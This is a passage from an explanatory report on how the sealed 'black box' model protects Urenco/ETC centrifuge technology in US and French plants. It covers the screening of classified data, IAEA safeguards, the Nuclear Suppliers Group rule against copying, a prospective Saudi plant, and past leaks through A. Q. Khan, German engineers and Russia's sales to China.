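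These agreements limit what American officials may do with their knowledge of the centrifuge and whom they may tell, but none forbids them to learn about it. The agreements provide only for information connected with building and running a plant, which may limit how much the NRC learns. A regulator has to know how a machine might fail and what it would release, but it has little reason to ask how ETC makes a rotor.

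The NRC also enforces the secrecy rules on site. The Eunice plant needed the NRC's authorisation before it could use its classified computer networks. The NRC granted interim authorisation on 30 July 2021, and its main condition was that the plant adopt a federal set of security controls. Urenco USA's *UUSA License Amendment Request LAR 24-04* (2025) gave the NRC further information about the operator's plan for protecting classified matter.

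The rules apply to the supplier's staff too. In *Louisiana Energy Services, LLC (d/b/a URENCO USA) (EA-18-161)*, the NRC cited the operator in 2019 because an employee of ETC's American arm had taken a classified component from its authorised storage place, and the component had then left the site. ETC had supplied the component, but it was graded "Confidential-Restricted Data", an American secrecy category.

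The duty to report leaks is uneven. If transferred information is lost or disclosed in the United States, the NRC must tell the Quadripartite Agency without delay. But under Article X the Europeans need not report a loss of information that did not originate in the United States. For example, if someone stole the design of the Tennessee centrifuges from Almelo, the Paris Agreement would not require the Dutch government to tell the Americans. The country where a leak happens investigates it and decides whether to prosecute. If the leak is one that must be reported, the other side may submit information to the prosecutors and learns the outcome.

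### Why the plant's data becomes an American secret

The term Restricted Data comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Dutch government summarises it as covering all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. Special nuclear material includes enriched uranium, so information about how an enrichment plant performs can become Restricted Data as soon as it exists, even though the centrifuges are European.

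This created a problem for the supplier, because ETC needs operating data to keep a plant running safely and efficiently, and American law does not allow Restricted Data to go to foreigners without a nuclear cooperation agreement. Someone at Almelo who asked why centrifuges in New Mexico were failing would be asking for Restricted Data. The Europeans argued throughout the negotiations that, whatever its status under American law, the data came only from using their own technology and ETC would learn nothing new from it.

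The governments avoided the problem by agreeing, in Article II of both the Washington and the Paris Agreement, that the United States communicates no Restricted Data within the meaning of the Act and that European access to the plant's data doesn't count as communication. This reasoning depends on the Europeans already knowing what the data contains, and an Annex to each agreement sets up a procedure to check that they do. The Dutch government says the United States requested the Annex to the Paris Agreement.

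Data is not new if its technological content is "of a type that is already familiar and available" to the company from its operations outside the United States, even if the company has never recorded that exact value. If ETC has seen many similar readings, another one adds nothing, but a reading far outside its experience might teach its engineers something about the design.

The Europeans also wanted to keep American secrecy rules from spreading to their own work. A minute signed with the Washington Agreement confirms that the agreement does not restrict how centrifuge data generated outside the United States is used outside the country. A similar minute to the Paris Agreement guarantees the Europeans continued access to comparable technology outside the United States.

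### How the screening works

The procedure in the Paris Annex closely follows the one written for URENCO in 1992, with changes to accommodate ETC and Areva. It works like this:

1. **The supplier writes a Technology Guide.** The four governments, acting through ETC and where appropriate URENCO or Areva, describe the classified data they expect the plant to produce. For each type of data the guide gives the full range of possible values and, within it, the range of average performance. It also covers equipment faults and what a failed centrifuge might reveal. Records from other plants must support it, including records of their rarest and most extreme incidents.
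2. **The American government reviews the guide** and has to accept it before anyone can rely on it. The suppliers can propose updates at any time, but an update applies only to data produced afterwards.
3. **A classifier checks data before it goes to Europeans.** This person must be a United States citizen whom the NRC has approved, but works for the plant or under contract to it. Data that fits the guide can go, and anything sent abroad passes through the NRC.
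4. **The classifier holds back data that doesn't fit** and refers it through the NRC to the American government. If the government thinks the data may be new, it consults one or more of the European governments without revealing the data. They can then try to show that the supplier already knows this kind of result.
5. **The NRC audits the transfers**, once a year or at some other interval. It has access to all the Restricted Data that went to Europeans, and compares a broad random sample of the plant's data with the guide.
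6. **New data stays in the United States.** The governments then discuss whether similar data is likely to appear again. If so, the American government must either find a practicable way to keep it back or seek a formal cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act.

The Paris version adds a rule about nationality because URENCO and Areva have different experience. If data was familiar to URENCO from its three European plants but new to Areva, ETC could receive it but would have to keep it from its French employees. Likewise, ETC would have to keep data that was familiar to Areva but new to URENCO from its British, Dutch and German employees.

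The screening has gaps. The classifier need only make a good-faith effort, as far as practicable, and may work for the company that wants the data sent. The Annex also states that the presence of the suppliers' technicians limits what the check can achieve. A technician from Almelo helping to repair a cascade, for example, may see a reading before the classifier does. The governments evidently accepted this because they considered a transfer of new data "a remote possibility".

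Protecting American secrets from the suppliers also requires the suppliers to reveal more of their own. To get its operating data back, ETC must give the American government a documented account of how its centrifuges perform, including their worst failures. The government can read this account, but Article XI bars it from using the information for American enrichment.

### An example: a reading outside the guide's range

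Suppose Orano's planned plant in Tennessee is running, and ETC's engineers at Almelo want to know how many of its centrifuges are failing. The real figures are secret, so those here are invented. The Technology Guide gives a full range of 0.1% to 1.0% of machines failing each year, and an average range of 0.2% to 0.4%.

The plant has annual failure rates for three cascades. The first is 0.3%, which is within the average range, so the classifier can release it. The second is 0.8%, which is above average but within the full range. The guide describes divergences of this kind, so the classifier can release that figure too. The third cascade recently had a dip in its power supply, and its rate is 1.6%.

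The classifier holds back the third figure and sends it to the NRC. The American government decides that the figure may be new to ETC. It tells the Dutch government, for example, that a failure rate recorded after a power disturbance falls outside the guide, but it doesn't give the number. ETC has to show that the figure contains nothing new to it, without knowing what the figure is. Its best chance is to search its records for the worst comparable incidents and present them.

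If a European plant once lost machines at a rate of 2.1% after a similar dip, the Americans can accept that 1.6% is nothing new and release it. ETC could then add the European incident to the guide, so that the classifier could pass similar readings in future. If the worst European case was 1.1%, and no other evidence covers rates up to 1.6%, the American figure stays in the United States. ETC would then have to advise on the fault without officially knowing how serious it was, unless its technicians at the plant had already seen the figure.

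The governments would then consider whether the dip could happen again. If a freak storm caused it, they could take no further action. If an unreliable local grid made more such readings likely, the American government would have to find a way to screen them out or negotiate the cooperation agreement that the Annex was meant to make unnecessary.

If the classifier instead missed the figure and sent it to Almelo, the audit might discover the mistake months later, provided the NRC's sample included the reading. The Americans could still ask whether the figure was new, but they couldn't take it back. The Washington Annex accounts for this by requiring new data to be withheld only if URENCO hasn't already had access to it. The Paris Annex leaves out that condition, but this would not help once ETC's engineers had read the figure.

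### The plants in Idaho and Tennessee

No plant has yet operated under the Paris Agreement, so only the 1992 version of the procedure can have been used, at Eunice.

Areva's Eagle Rock plant in Idaho, announced in 2008, was the reason for negotiating the agreement. According to the Dutch government, Areva thought it had to begin deliveries in 2014 to take advantage of the American market. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NRC accepted Orano's license application for the Project Ike enrichment facility* (2026) recounts that the NRC issued the licence in 2011, but Areva suspended the project that year. The NRC ended the licence in 2018 at the company's request.

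The order of events is puzzling, because ETC's classified data could not be sent to the United States until the agreement was in force, and the NRC issued the licence before that. The NRC may have been able to decide on the application before receiving the data.

In September 2024, Orano chose Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for the second project, a plant called Project IKE. World Nuclear News' *Orano submits environmental report for Project IKE* puts the total cost at nearly $5 billion, and the Department of Energy has selected Orano to receive $900 million of that. The Paris Agreement should cover the plant without a new treaty, because it defines "AREVA" to include its subsidiaries and possible legal successors.

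Orano completed its application on 27 March 2026. The NRC let Orano submit the part on protecting classified matter and equipment separately, by 21 September, according to the agency's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026). It accepted the rest for detailed review on 21 May. The notice describes a plant that would enrich uranium to at most 8% uranium-235, but a later NRC notice about the environmental review gives a limit of 10%. Both limits are above the level in ordinary reactor fuel and well below weapons grade.

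The NRC had planned to finish its review by 30 April 2027, on an accelerated schedule that relied partly on similarities with Eagle Rock. It moved the date to 20 June 2027 in a letter of 27 October 2026, after Orano asked for more time to answer its questions. World Nuclear News' *NRC extends Project Ike review timetable* (2026) reports that Orano had not supplied the detailed comparison with the Eagle Rock application that the NRC expected, and that NRC staff found few similarities that could speed up their work. Orano expects to submit its remaining answers by 14 December. The NRC must also prepare an environmental impact statement and hold a hearing before it can issue the licence. Orano still expects to start enriching uranium in 2031.

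## Who can see inside the machines in a working plant?

In principle, only ETC's own staff at the plant can see inside the machines. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, every European and American plant with ETC's centrifuges is a black box even to URENCO and Areva, which run the plants. In practice, Hibbs and Rengifo found a few "gray" areas, where ETC had given limited classified information to regulators and to people building centrifuges for installation. In the United States, a small number of people at the NRC and at URENCO's American subsidiary had received some information about the centrifuge's design.

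### Assembling and installing the machines

ETC develops, makes and installs the centrifuges, according to World Nuclear News' *US enrichment plant begins accelerated review*. But a centrifuge does not have to arrive at the plant as a finished, closed unit. The fullest description of on-site work is for a plant that Orano has yet to build at Oak Ridge. Orano's *Enrichment Facility License Application* (2026) includes a Centrifuge Assembly Building, where workers will store components, assemble the centrifuges and hold them until a cascade is ready. The building will also contain a test facility and a "post-mortem" facility, presumably for taking apart failed machines.

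Each centrifuge at Oak Ridge will therefore be open to view in the United States at least once, during assembly, and possibly again if it fails. The plant will have 96 cascades of several hundred centrifuges each, so tens of thousands of machines will need to be assembled.

Orano's American subsidiary is responsible for building, testing, starting and running the plant. As each system passes its acceptance tests, the construction team will hand it over to the operating team, along with its design information and records, and the operating team will then maintain it. Taken literally, that handover would include the cascades, but ETC's rules presumably limit the records to what an operator needs, and ETC's technicians will supervise the installation.

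Even so, the operator will hold some of the supplier's secrets. Orano expects the plant to handle centrifuge technology classified as Secret and Confidential Restricted Data. American rules normally restrict foreign-owned companies from handling such material, and the French state owns about 90% of Orano. The NRC waived the foreign-ownership requirements in January 2026, as it had for Areva's American subsidiary in 2012. The waiver makes sense if the plant's main secrets originally came from Europe. As a result, a cleared employee in Tennessee may read documents that Orano's shareholding in ETC does not entitle its directors in France to see.

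At Eunice the supplier and the operator also work side by side. URENCO USA advertised for a technician to operate enrichment and other production equipment at both URENCO USA and ETC (*ETC - Assembly & Installation Technician*, January 2026). The NRC's list of requests received in 2023 includes one to approve a security plan for the information systems of ETC's American arm and a separate one for URENCO USA's classified network, both under URENCO USA's licence. ETC evidently has its own classified systems on the project, but URENCO USA answers to the regulator for them, as it did for the ETC employee's breach in 2019.

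It is less clear who removes a failed centrifuge. ETC has the strongest reason to want the job, because a broken machine exposes its materials and construction, and ETC's engineers need to learn why it broke.

Evidence about Tricastin is more indirect. A side letter printed with the UK government's *Cardiff Agreement* (2005), an early copy of the treaty text, lists a "Cascade Supply Agreement" among Areva's contracts with URENCO. The name suggests that ETC supplies complete cascades rather than individual machines. Orano bases the organisation of its Tennessee plant on more than a decade of running Georges Besse II, so the two sites probably divide the work in similar ways. The treaty's clearance rules apply at Tricastin, and even a cleared visitor from another of the four countries needs written accreditation, stating the scope and duration of the visit, to enter a restricted area.

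### What the operator's staff know

Most of the work in an enrichment plant takes place outside the centrifuges. In the process Orano describes, staff weigh and heat each cylinder of natural uranium hexafluoride, purge air and hydrogen fluoride from the gas, and feed it to the cascades. Pumps then draw off the enriched gas and the tails into chilled cylinders, where both solidify. Instruments measure the enrichment of all three flows, and staff take a liquid sample from every product cylinder before it goes to a customer. They can also blend two batches to reach the enrichment a customer ordered.

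The plant manager at Oak Ridge must have a degree in engineering or science and ten years of nuclear experience, and must understand the enrichment process and its controls as they affect safety. The application does not list centrifuge design among the required subjects.

However, operators can hardly avoid learning how well the machines perform. Each group of twelve cascades at Oak Ridge should produce about 925,000 SWU a year, or about 77,000 per cascade. Anyone who also knows how many centrifuges a cascade contains can work out the average output of one. The staff who look after the power supply may be able to infer how fast the rotors spin, and the maintenance records will show how often machines fail. A competitor would find these figures useful as targets but would not learn from them which materials to use or how to keep a rotor stable at speed. The screening procedure in the American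 agreements governs this kind of operating data.

The "gray" areas go beyond performance. The NRC must be satisfied that a plant is safe before licensing it, and it reviewed the Eunice application from December 2003 to June 2005. According to the NRC, the review covered normal operation and accidents, the protection of nuclear material and classified matter, and the accounting for uranium. To judge what happens when a rotor breaks at full speed, a regulator may need to know something about the rotor and its casing. The people assembling the machines also have to see the parts.

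Hibbs and Rengifo write that the information shared in this way is divided up by need to know. A working group on security at ETC reports to the Quadripartite Committee and regularly discusses these matters with ETC's management. Their account dates from 2013 and gives no numbers, but Orano's plan to hold Secret centrifuge data in Tennessee fits it well. Eunice had more than 500 employees and contractors when Urenco (2024) announced the first new machines of its current expansion. If only a few people still have access to design information, the plant remains a black box to nearly everyone who works there, though not to the operating company as a whole.

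### How inspectors check the uranium

The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, inspect enrichment plants to confirm that operators are using them as declared. An operator could cheat by diverting declared uranium, enriching undeclared uranium, or enriching uranium further than declared. Inspectors can look for all of these without seeing the centrifuge's drawings.

They start with accounting. Over a given period, the uranium-235 that has gone missing on paper is:

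material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

In a perfectly measured plant with no losses, all the uranium would be accounted for. Inspectors can check the operator's figures by weighing cylinders and analysing samples, all outside the cascade halls.

In a large plant, though, small measurement errors can add up to a lot of uranium. At full capacity, the Oak Ridge plant could make about 1,070 tonnes of 4.5% enriched uranium a year, assuming tails of 0.25%. This would take about 9,900 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 70 tonnes of uranium-235. If the yearly balance were accurate to 0.2%, the uncertainty would be about 140 kg. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a country to make a bomb. Low-enriched uranium would need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, but an accounting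 error of this size could still hide a serious diversion.

Accounting also takes time, and a cascade can work quickly. Making 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment takes about 5,800 SWU from natural uranium, which one Oak Ridge cascade could in theory do in 27 days. Starting with 4.5% uranium from the plant's own stock, it takes about 1,300 SWU, or six days for one cascade. That would use about 650 kg of uranium, less than half of what a standard product cylinder holds. A real operator would take longer, because they would first have to rearrange the pipework or pass the gas through repeatedly. Inspectors therefore need to look at the cascades themselves from time to time, at short notice.

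### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Access to the cascade halls was the hardest point to settle because the halls contain the secret technology. Disagreement among governments and inspectorates had delayed a standard approach for more than a decade when the Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980. Its members were the six states that then held centrifuge technology and were willing to negotiate (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany), plus the IAEA and Euratom. Menzel (1984), who led the American delegation, explains in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that the aim was to make inspections credible while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on operators.

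The project concluded on 4 February 1983 and recommended "limited-frequency unannounced access", under which IAEA inspectors may enter the cascade areas without advance warning, but only a limited number of times. They combine these visits with checks elsewhere in the plant. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project judged that this would meet the agency's objectives while minimising the risk of revealing sensitive information, and that it should apply equally to all holders of the technology. Equal treatment mattered commercially because no company wanted to expose its plant more than its competitors did. The participating governments, including the two with nuclear weapons, promised to use the approach at their existing and future centrifuge plants.

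Inspectors in the halls see closed casings and pipes. This is enough for their purpose, because an operator who wanted much higher enrichment would usually have to connect the cascades differently or add points for feeding and withdrawing gas. Inspectors can also detect highly enriched gas by holding a detector against a pipe, since uranium-235 emits gamma rays that pass through the metal. Since the 1990s they have wiped surfaces with cloths and sent the dust to laboratories, which can measure the enrichment of individual uranium particles. The operator would need to explain any particle enriched far above the declared level.

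URENCO's three governments also struggled throughout the first year to form a common position, as Walker (2017) shows in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*. He draws on documents released by the American, British and German governments. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make a separate arrangement with the IAEA for inspecting the Almelo plant. Walker accepts that the partnership may have slowed safeguards at Almelo, but he thinks the stronger argument is that its value in preventing the spread of the technology, together with the jointly negotiated approach, outweighed what a separate Dutch deal would have achieved.

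France took no part in the project. When it joined ETC, the side letter to the Treaty of Cardiff committed the four governments to use their "best endeavours" to bring French plants under IAEA safeguards equivalent to those at URENCO's European plants. These were to include each country's Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access and more information. Having the American plants on the list of sites open to the IAEA does not guarantee regular inspections.

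Inspections check what happens to the uranium. Accounting at a declared plant would not reveal that an employee had copied a drawing, or that someone had used it to build a second plant elsewhere. The Additional Protocol helps because it lets the IAEA visit places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge factories, and ask for access to undeclared sites, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American non-proliferation group.

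### The rule against copying

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 states that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, has made part of the black-box model a general rule. Its members tightened the conditions for exporting enrichment technology in June 2011, and the IAEA circulated the new text the following month as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011).

The current version of the rule on copying is in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023). It applies to any enrichment technology that had produced enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008, which includes ETC's. Suppliers should avoid, "as far as practicable", transferring the design and manufacturing technology behind the equipment, and should seek the recipient's agreement to take the equipment under conditions that do not allow anyone to replicate the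 plant.

The recipient must also comply fully with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and have an agreement with the supplier that covers non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and transfers to third countries. Suppliers should seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium above 20%, and should design the plant to make such enrichment as difficult as practicable. The recipient should have an Additional Protocol in force or, until it does, apply suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional accounting system.

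The rule has several limits:

- **It is not legally binding.** Each government applies it through its own export controls, and the wording leaves room for judgement about what is practicable.
- **It doesn't specify how to prevent copying.** A supplier could use sealed machines, its own technicians, contractual penalties or some combination. The guidelines encourage suppliers to take part in the plants they supply, as an alternative to purely national ones, but don't require it.
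- **It allows some sharing.** Suppliers should give regulators and operators what they need for safe installation and operation, without divulging "enabling technology". This covers much of what happens in the gray areas, although the design information that Hibbs and Rengifo describe must come close to the limit.
- **Partners may share more than customers.** Members of a multinational enrichment enterprise may hold and exchange the enabling technology if they agree to do so. URENCO and Orano could therefore share ETC's designs without breaching the guidelines, if the partners approved.
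- **It is aimed at states without nuclear weapons.** The guidelines' opening paragraph applies their principles to transfers to such states, and extends only the controls on retransfer to all countries.

France and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so the rule on copying doesn't directly cover ETC's supply to either of them. It also wouldn't have covered Russia's sales of centrifuges to China, which began before the rule existed. ETC's hosts are bound mainly by the treaties they signed. The group's rule would matter more if a supplier used the same model in a country without nuclear weapons or an enrichment industry of its own.

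### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia could become the first such host of an American plant. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, signed in July 2026, allows enrichment if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study. The limit would be 5%, or up to 20% after a further study. The Arms Control Association cites reports that the United States would build a "black box" plant to keep the centrifuge technology from the Saudis. The published text contains no such plan, though two side letters remain secret. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The association warns that information could leak through the study itself, the Saudi nuclear regulator or the declarations Saudi Arabia must make to the IAEA, and that the Saudis could seize the plant if relations broke down. The first two routes resemble the gray areas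 at Eunice, where building and licensing the plant required ETC to share classified information. The agreement also replaces the Additional Protocol with a narrower arrangement for sites involved in the cooperation, which the association considers a departure from the suppliers' guidelines. It is uncertain whether the United States intends to allow enrichment at all. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) quotes President Trump's post after the signing: "There will be no enrichment of material!" The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to take effect in December 2026, so a two-year study would run until about the end of 2028.

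## Has the centrifuge technology leaked?

The technology has leaked at least twice. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied URENCO's designs. In the second half of the 1980s two German engineers sold a newer design to Iraq. All three men got access through jobs in URENCO's own countries, and both leaks happened well before ETC existed or URENCO had a plant abroad.

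It is harder to tell whether anything has leaked from the plants in the United States and France, because a successful theft can stay hidden for years. Russia's sale of centrifuge plants to China gives some idea of what a host country might learn, since China later built large numbers of its own centrifuges.

### How Khan got access

Khan worked from May 1972 to December 1975 for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did research for URENCO. He had an office at the Almelo plant by late 1974, according to Expatica, a news site. Dirk Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear documentation centre, says in a critical history of URENCO that Khan copied the technology of a Dutch centrifuge that was very advanced for its time.

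Khan's colleague Frits Veerman says he began to voice suspicions about him in 1974, after seeing secret drawings at Khan's home. The economics minister, Ruud Lubbers, heard in 1975 that Khan was stealing secrets. In Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA’s request*, Lubbers says the CIA wanted Khan left free so that it could follow him and learn more. His account, given on the radio thirty years later, conveniently shares the blame with Washington, but it fits with the lack of any arrest. In December 1975 Khan went on holiday to Pakistan and did not return.

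URENCO's rules should have stopped Khan earlier, because a national of a fourth country needed the Joint Committee's express agreement to see confidential information. Norman Lamont, then a junior British energy minister, told the House of Commons in December 1979 that the Dutch had never asked for this agreement in Khan's case. They also hadn't told the committee about his departure, and they reported the breach only long after it happened.

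The Dutch government officially told Britain and West Germany about Khan's espionage on 16 June 1979, three and a half years after he had left and eleven weeks after a German television documentary had revealed it. A decade earlier, while the three countries were negotiating the partnership, the Dutch had also concealed an accident that destroyed all 70 centrifuges in their test installation.

The delay in reporting Khan may have helped Pakistan buy centrifuge equipment from Britain. In December 1977 Pakistan ordered about 20 pieces of electrical equipment for running centrifuges from a British company, which shipped them the following August. The company's employees guessed what the equipment was for but assumed that the Pakistanis would never manage to operate it. The British government froze these exports only after a larger second order had caused alarm. Since the government acted once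 it understood the equipment's purpose, an earlier Dutch warning might well have stopped the first order.

Dutch ministers at first played the affair down, and in May 1979 the economics minister denied that Pakistan had obtained its knowledge directly from URENCO's Dutch company. A working party of officials investigated, and on 17 January 1980 Margaret Thatcher told the Commons that Britain had received the working party's report in confidence (Hansard (1980)). The Dutch parliament did not receive the report until 29 February, according to a later answer in Hansard.

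Parliament received a heavily censored version of the Khan report, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, an entry on a Dutch website about the history of nuclear energy. In the published version, the officials said they could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power, but they found it plausible that Pakistan had acquired the knowledge through him. In January 2005 a Dutch radio programme revealed that the secret version of July 1979 had been more definite, and that officials had already known Khan had been able to copy the advanced design (Kernenergie in Nederland).

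A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983. An appeal court acquitted him in March 1985 because nobody could show that he had received the summons.

### Where the stolen design went

Pakistan used centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium for its nuclear arms, and Khan became a national hero. In February 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1986 and 1993. Iran and Libya have admitted dealing with his network, while North Korea denies buying enrichment technology, according to *The A.Q. Khan network*, from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI. Pakistan's government maintains that Khan acted for his own gain.

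Inspectors found centrifuges in Iran and Libya that derived from URENCO's designs, which supports the confession. Bannink writes that the machines had a "Dutch fingerprint". *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (2004), by Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, reports that the IAEA and the Dutch authorities had recently confirmed the link. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 without a working enrichment plant, but Iran went on to enrich uranium on an industrial scale.

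It was less clear whether Khan had taken everything himself. Stop Wapenhandel pointed out that Pakistan seemed to have had access to both the older and the newer Dutch designs. It asked the government whether Khan had also copied the newer design or whether someone else had leaked it. The secret findings that came out in 2005 point to Khan, but they don't rule out a second source.

Besides the drawings, Pakistan also needed materials, components and advice to build a plant, and much of this came from European firms and people Khan knew. Bannink, Diehl and Mariotte, in *URENCO’s Role In The Nuclear Fuel Chain*, written for the anti-nuclear organisations WISE and NIRS, blame security problems and help from Khan's former teachers and colleagues, some of it unwitting. Bannink cites a list of eleven European contacts, most of whom were convicted of smuggling. One was Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend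 from Khan's student days, who received an 18-month sentence in January 2009 for illegal exports to Pakistan. Stricter export controls could therefore have slowed Pakistan even after the drawings had leaked.

### The German engineers and Iraq

The theft of centrifuge designs for Iraq resembled Khan's. According to Bannink, the thieves were former employees of MAN, an engineering company then the main shareholder in Uranit, URENCO's German partner. Between 1985 and 1990, two of them, Stemmler and Schaab, copied secret drawings of URENCO's most modern centrifuge at Uranit's office and sold them to Iraq.

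The trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel* reported in October 1990 that centrifuge know-how might have reached Iraq. In January 1996, up to ten years after the theft, a second trade newsletter reported that the IAEA had learned how advanced the design was only after a senior Iraqi official fled to Jordan with sensitive documents.

It isn't clear how much Iraq built. Bannink writes that the IAEA discovered the advanced centrifuges themselves, but the headline of the 1996 article he cites refers only to a "design". The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme before Iraq had a working centrifuge plant, so any machines were probably prototypes. Hibbs and Rengifo confirm that agents of Iraq stole the technology but give no details. Bannink's version rests mainly on press reports and a Greenpeace study.

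Khan and the two Germans had all worked for companies on the supplier's side that had a legitimate reason to have access to the designs. FDO did URENCO's research, and MAN owned much of URENCO's German partner. Black-box terms bind a plant's operator and host, so they would not have prevented these thefts. Better vetting might have, and so might giving fewer companies access to the drawings. The creation of ETC helped with the second by putting the design work in one company.

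The partnership also made each government dependent on the others' security. Britain and West Germany lost control of a shared secret because of Dutch decisions they heard about only after it had leaked.

### Russia's plants in China

No customer of URENCO or ETC is known to have copied its centrifuges. The closest case is China, which bought centrifuge plants from Russia and then made its own machines.

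Russia's nuclear ministry, Minatom, was desperate for money when Russia and China signed their first agreement in December 1992. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004) puts the price of the first plant at about $150 million. Minatom signed an agreement with the Chinese to protect confidential information and shrouded some of the sensitive equipment, but not the centrifuges. It sent technology that the minister described as 15 years old. The Russians understood the commercial risk. One participant told an interviewer, "we are doing this at our own peril; but the money is good."

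China also had centrifuge experience of its own. *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Zhang, 2015) reports that China started centrifuge research in 1958 and built a pilot plant at Hanzhong in the mid-1980s. The plant did not work well, so China turned to Russia. The table covers both lines of work, mostly with Zhang's dates and capacities.

| Date | Plants with Russian centrifuges | China's own centrifuges |
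|---|---|---|
| 1958 | | Research begins |
| Mid-1980s | | Pilot plant at Hanzhong |
| 1992–1993 | Agreement and first contract | |
| 1997–1999 | Hanzhong, two phases, 0.5 million SWU a year | |
| 2001–2002 | Lanzhou, 0.5 million SWU | First machine from the national design institute |
| 2010 | | Demonstration plant at Lanzhou, 0.5 million SWU |
| 2012–2014 | Hanzhong, last phase, 0.5 million SWU | Three more plants, about 2.5 million SWU together |

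China opened its first commercial plant with its own machines 13 years after the first Russian plant started and 52 years after its own research began. Zhang estimates that by 2015 Chinese machines provided about two-thirds of China's civilian capacity of 4.5 million SWU a year.

#### Copying or earlier research?

Several facts suggest that China copied the Russian centrifuges, or at least adapted them closely. China had failed to build a satisfactory plant on its own in more than thirty years, but it had its own machine within five years of running Russian ones. The China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state company that operated the imported plants, began to "localise" the technology as the plants arrived. Russia supplied the centrifuges and technical help, while the Chinese built the plants and trained their workers on a pilot cascade set up by Minatom. Zhang concludes that the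 Chinese technology is likely based on the Russian.

CNNC disputes this. When it added a new generation of machines at Hanzhong, it said it had developed them independently and owned the intellectual property (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *China adds new enrichment facility at the Hanzhong plant*, 2018). It had also credited "a long period of painstaking research" for the first domestic machine at Lanzhou (World Nuclear News, *China builds uranium enrichment centrifuge*). CNNC would make these claims whether or not it had copied anything.

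Zhang's estimates of output offer some independent support. He calculates from the size of the buildings that the Chinese machines produce about 40% more than the Russian ones of the first three phases. If so, they were not direct copies. Russia supplied better machines for the last phase, but these began trials only in 2011, a year after China's demonstration plant opened. The estimate assumes that both kinds of plant arrange their machines similarly, and some Western experts doubt that the Chinese machines are better.

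Both explanations are probably right. Chinese engineers had decades of experience and knew what had gone wrong with their own machines, and they could see a reliable solution working at full scale in the Russian plants. Neither Bukharin nor Zhang reports that anyone took a Russian centrifuge apart.

Some of the knowledge may also have come by other routes. In 2000 Russian security officers arrested a Chinese national who was buying centrifuge documents and equipment from enrichment workers in the Urals. Bukharin does not say whom the buyer worked for. If he worked for the Chinese programme, China was seeking secrets from Russian employees even though it already had Russian centrifuges, and sealing those centrifuges would not have stopped it.

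Khan also reportedly gave URENCO technology to China in the early 1980s and helped with a plant at Hanzhong. Zhang can't establish whether Khan contributed much to the pilot project there. The pilot plant performed badly, so any help he gave can't have been enough.

Russia lost most of China's growing market. The phase agreed in 2008 was the last, and China has since relied mainly on its own plants. CNNC completed two more large plants in 2023 (Zhang 2023, *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023*). The expansion has continued, and Zhang (2025), in *China's Uranium Enrichment*, also raises possible military uses for the Emeishan site.

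#### Why ETC's hosts are in a different position

CNNC had the opportunity to learn from the Russian centrifuges because it ran them every day. It also had a motive, since it was developing a competing design and China wanted to be self-sufficient in enrichment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule against copying did not cover the sales.

In the United States and France, the operators belong to ETC's two owners, which have much less reason to copy machines that their own company supplies. Centrus, the American firm with the most to gain from seeing inside the machines, has no role at Eunice, and sixteen years after that plant opened it still runs only a small demonstration cascade. This suggests that hosting a European plant has not given American industry a working design, though Centrus already had its own design and might not have wanted to start again.

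ETC's record therefore doesn't show that sealing centrifuges would stop a determined host from copying them if it operated them itself. A state-run plant in Saudi Arabia, for example, would be closer to the Chinese case than to Eunice.

### Eunice and Tricastin

In 2019 the NRC cited the operator at Eunice over a single classified component that had left the site and was missing. Losing one part is not the same as losing the design, and the case doesn't establish that any foreign state benefited.

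Neither Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) nor Bannink (2020) describes a theft of centrifuge designs from Eunice or Tricastin. Bannink's omission is some evidence that none occurred, because he is looking for scandals and his chapter on them covers more than forty years of URENCO's history. But both accounts depend on what governments and the press have disclosed, and there are good reasons why a theft might not have been disclosed.

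Governments don't always tell even their closest partners about leaks. The Dutch government kept the Khan affair from Britain and West Germany for years. The Paris Agreement wouldn't require the European governments to tell the United States if someone stole ETC's designs in Europe, so American officials might learn of a theft only from their own intelligence services.

The public is even less likely to hear about a leak. When the Laka Foundation sought papers from URENCO's Joint Committee, an Amsterdam court ruled that the secrecy rules of the Treaty of Almelo took precedence over national law. Bannink concludes that the Dutch papers on URENCO's supervision will stay secret forever, whereas other Dutch state secrets come up for review after some years.

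An intelligence service may also prefer to keep quiet about a thief it is watching. If Lubbers's account is correct, both the Dutch government and the CIA knew about Khan in 1975, but newspapers at the time reported no leak.

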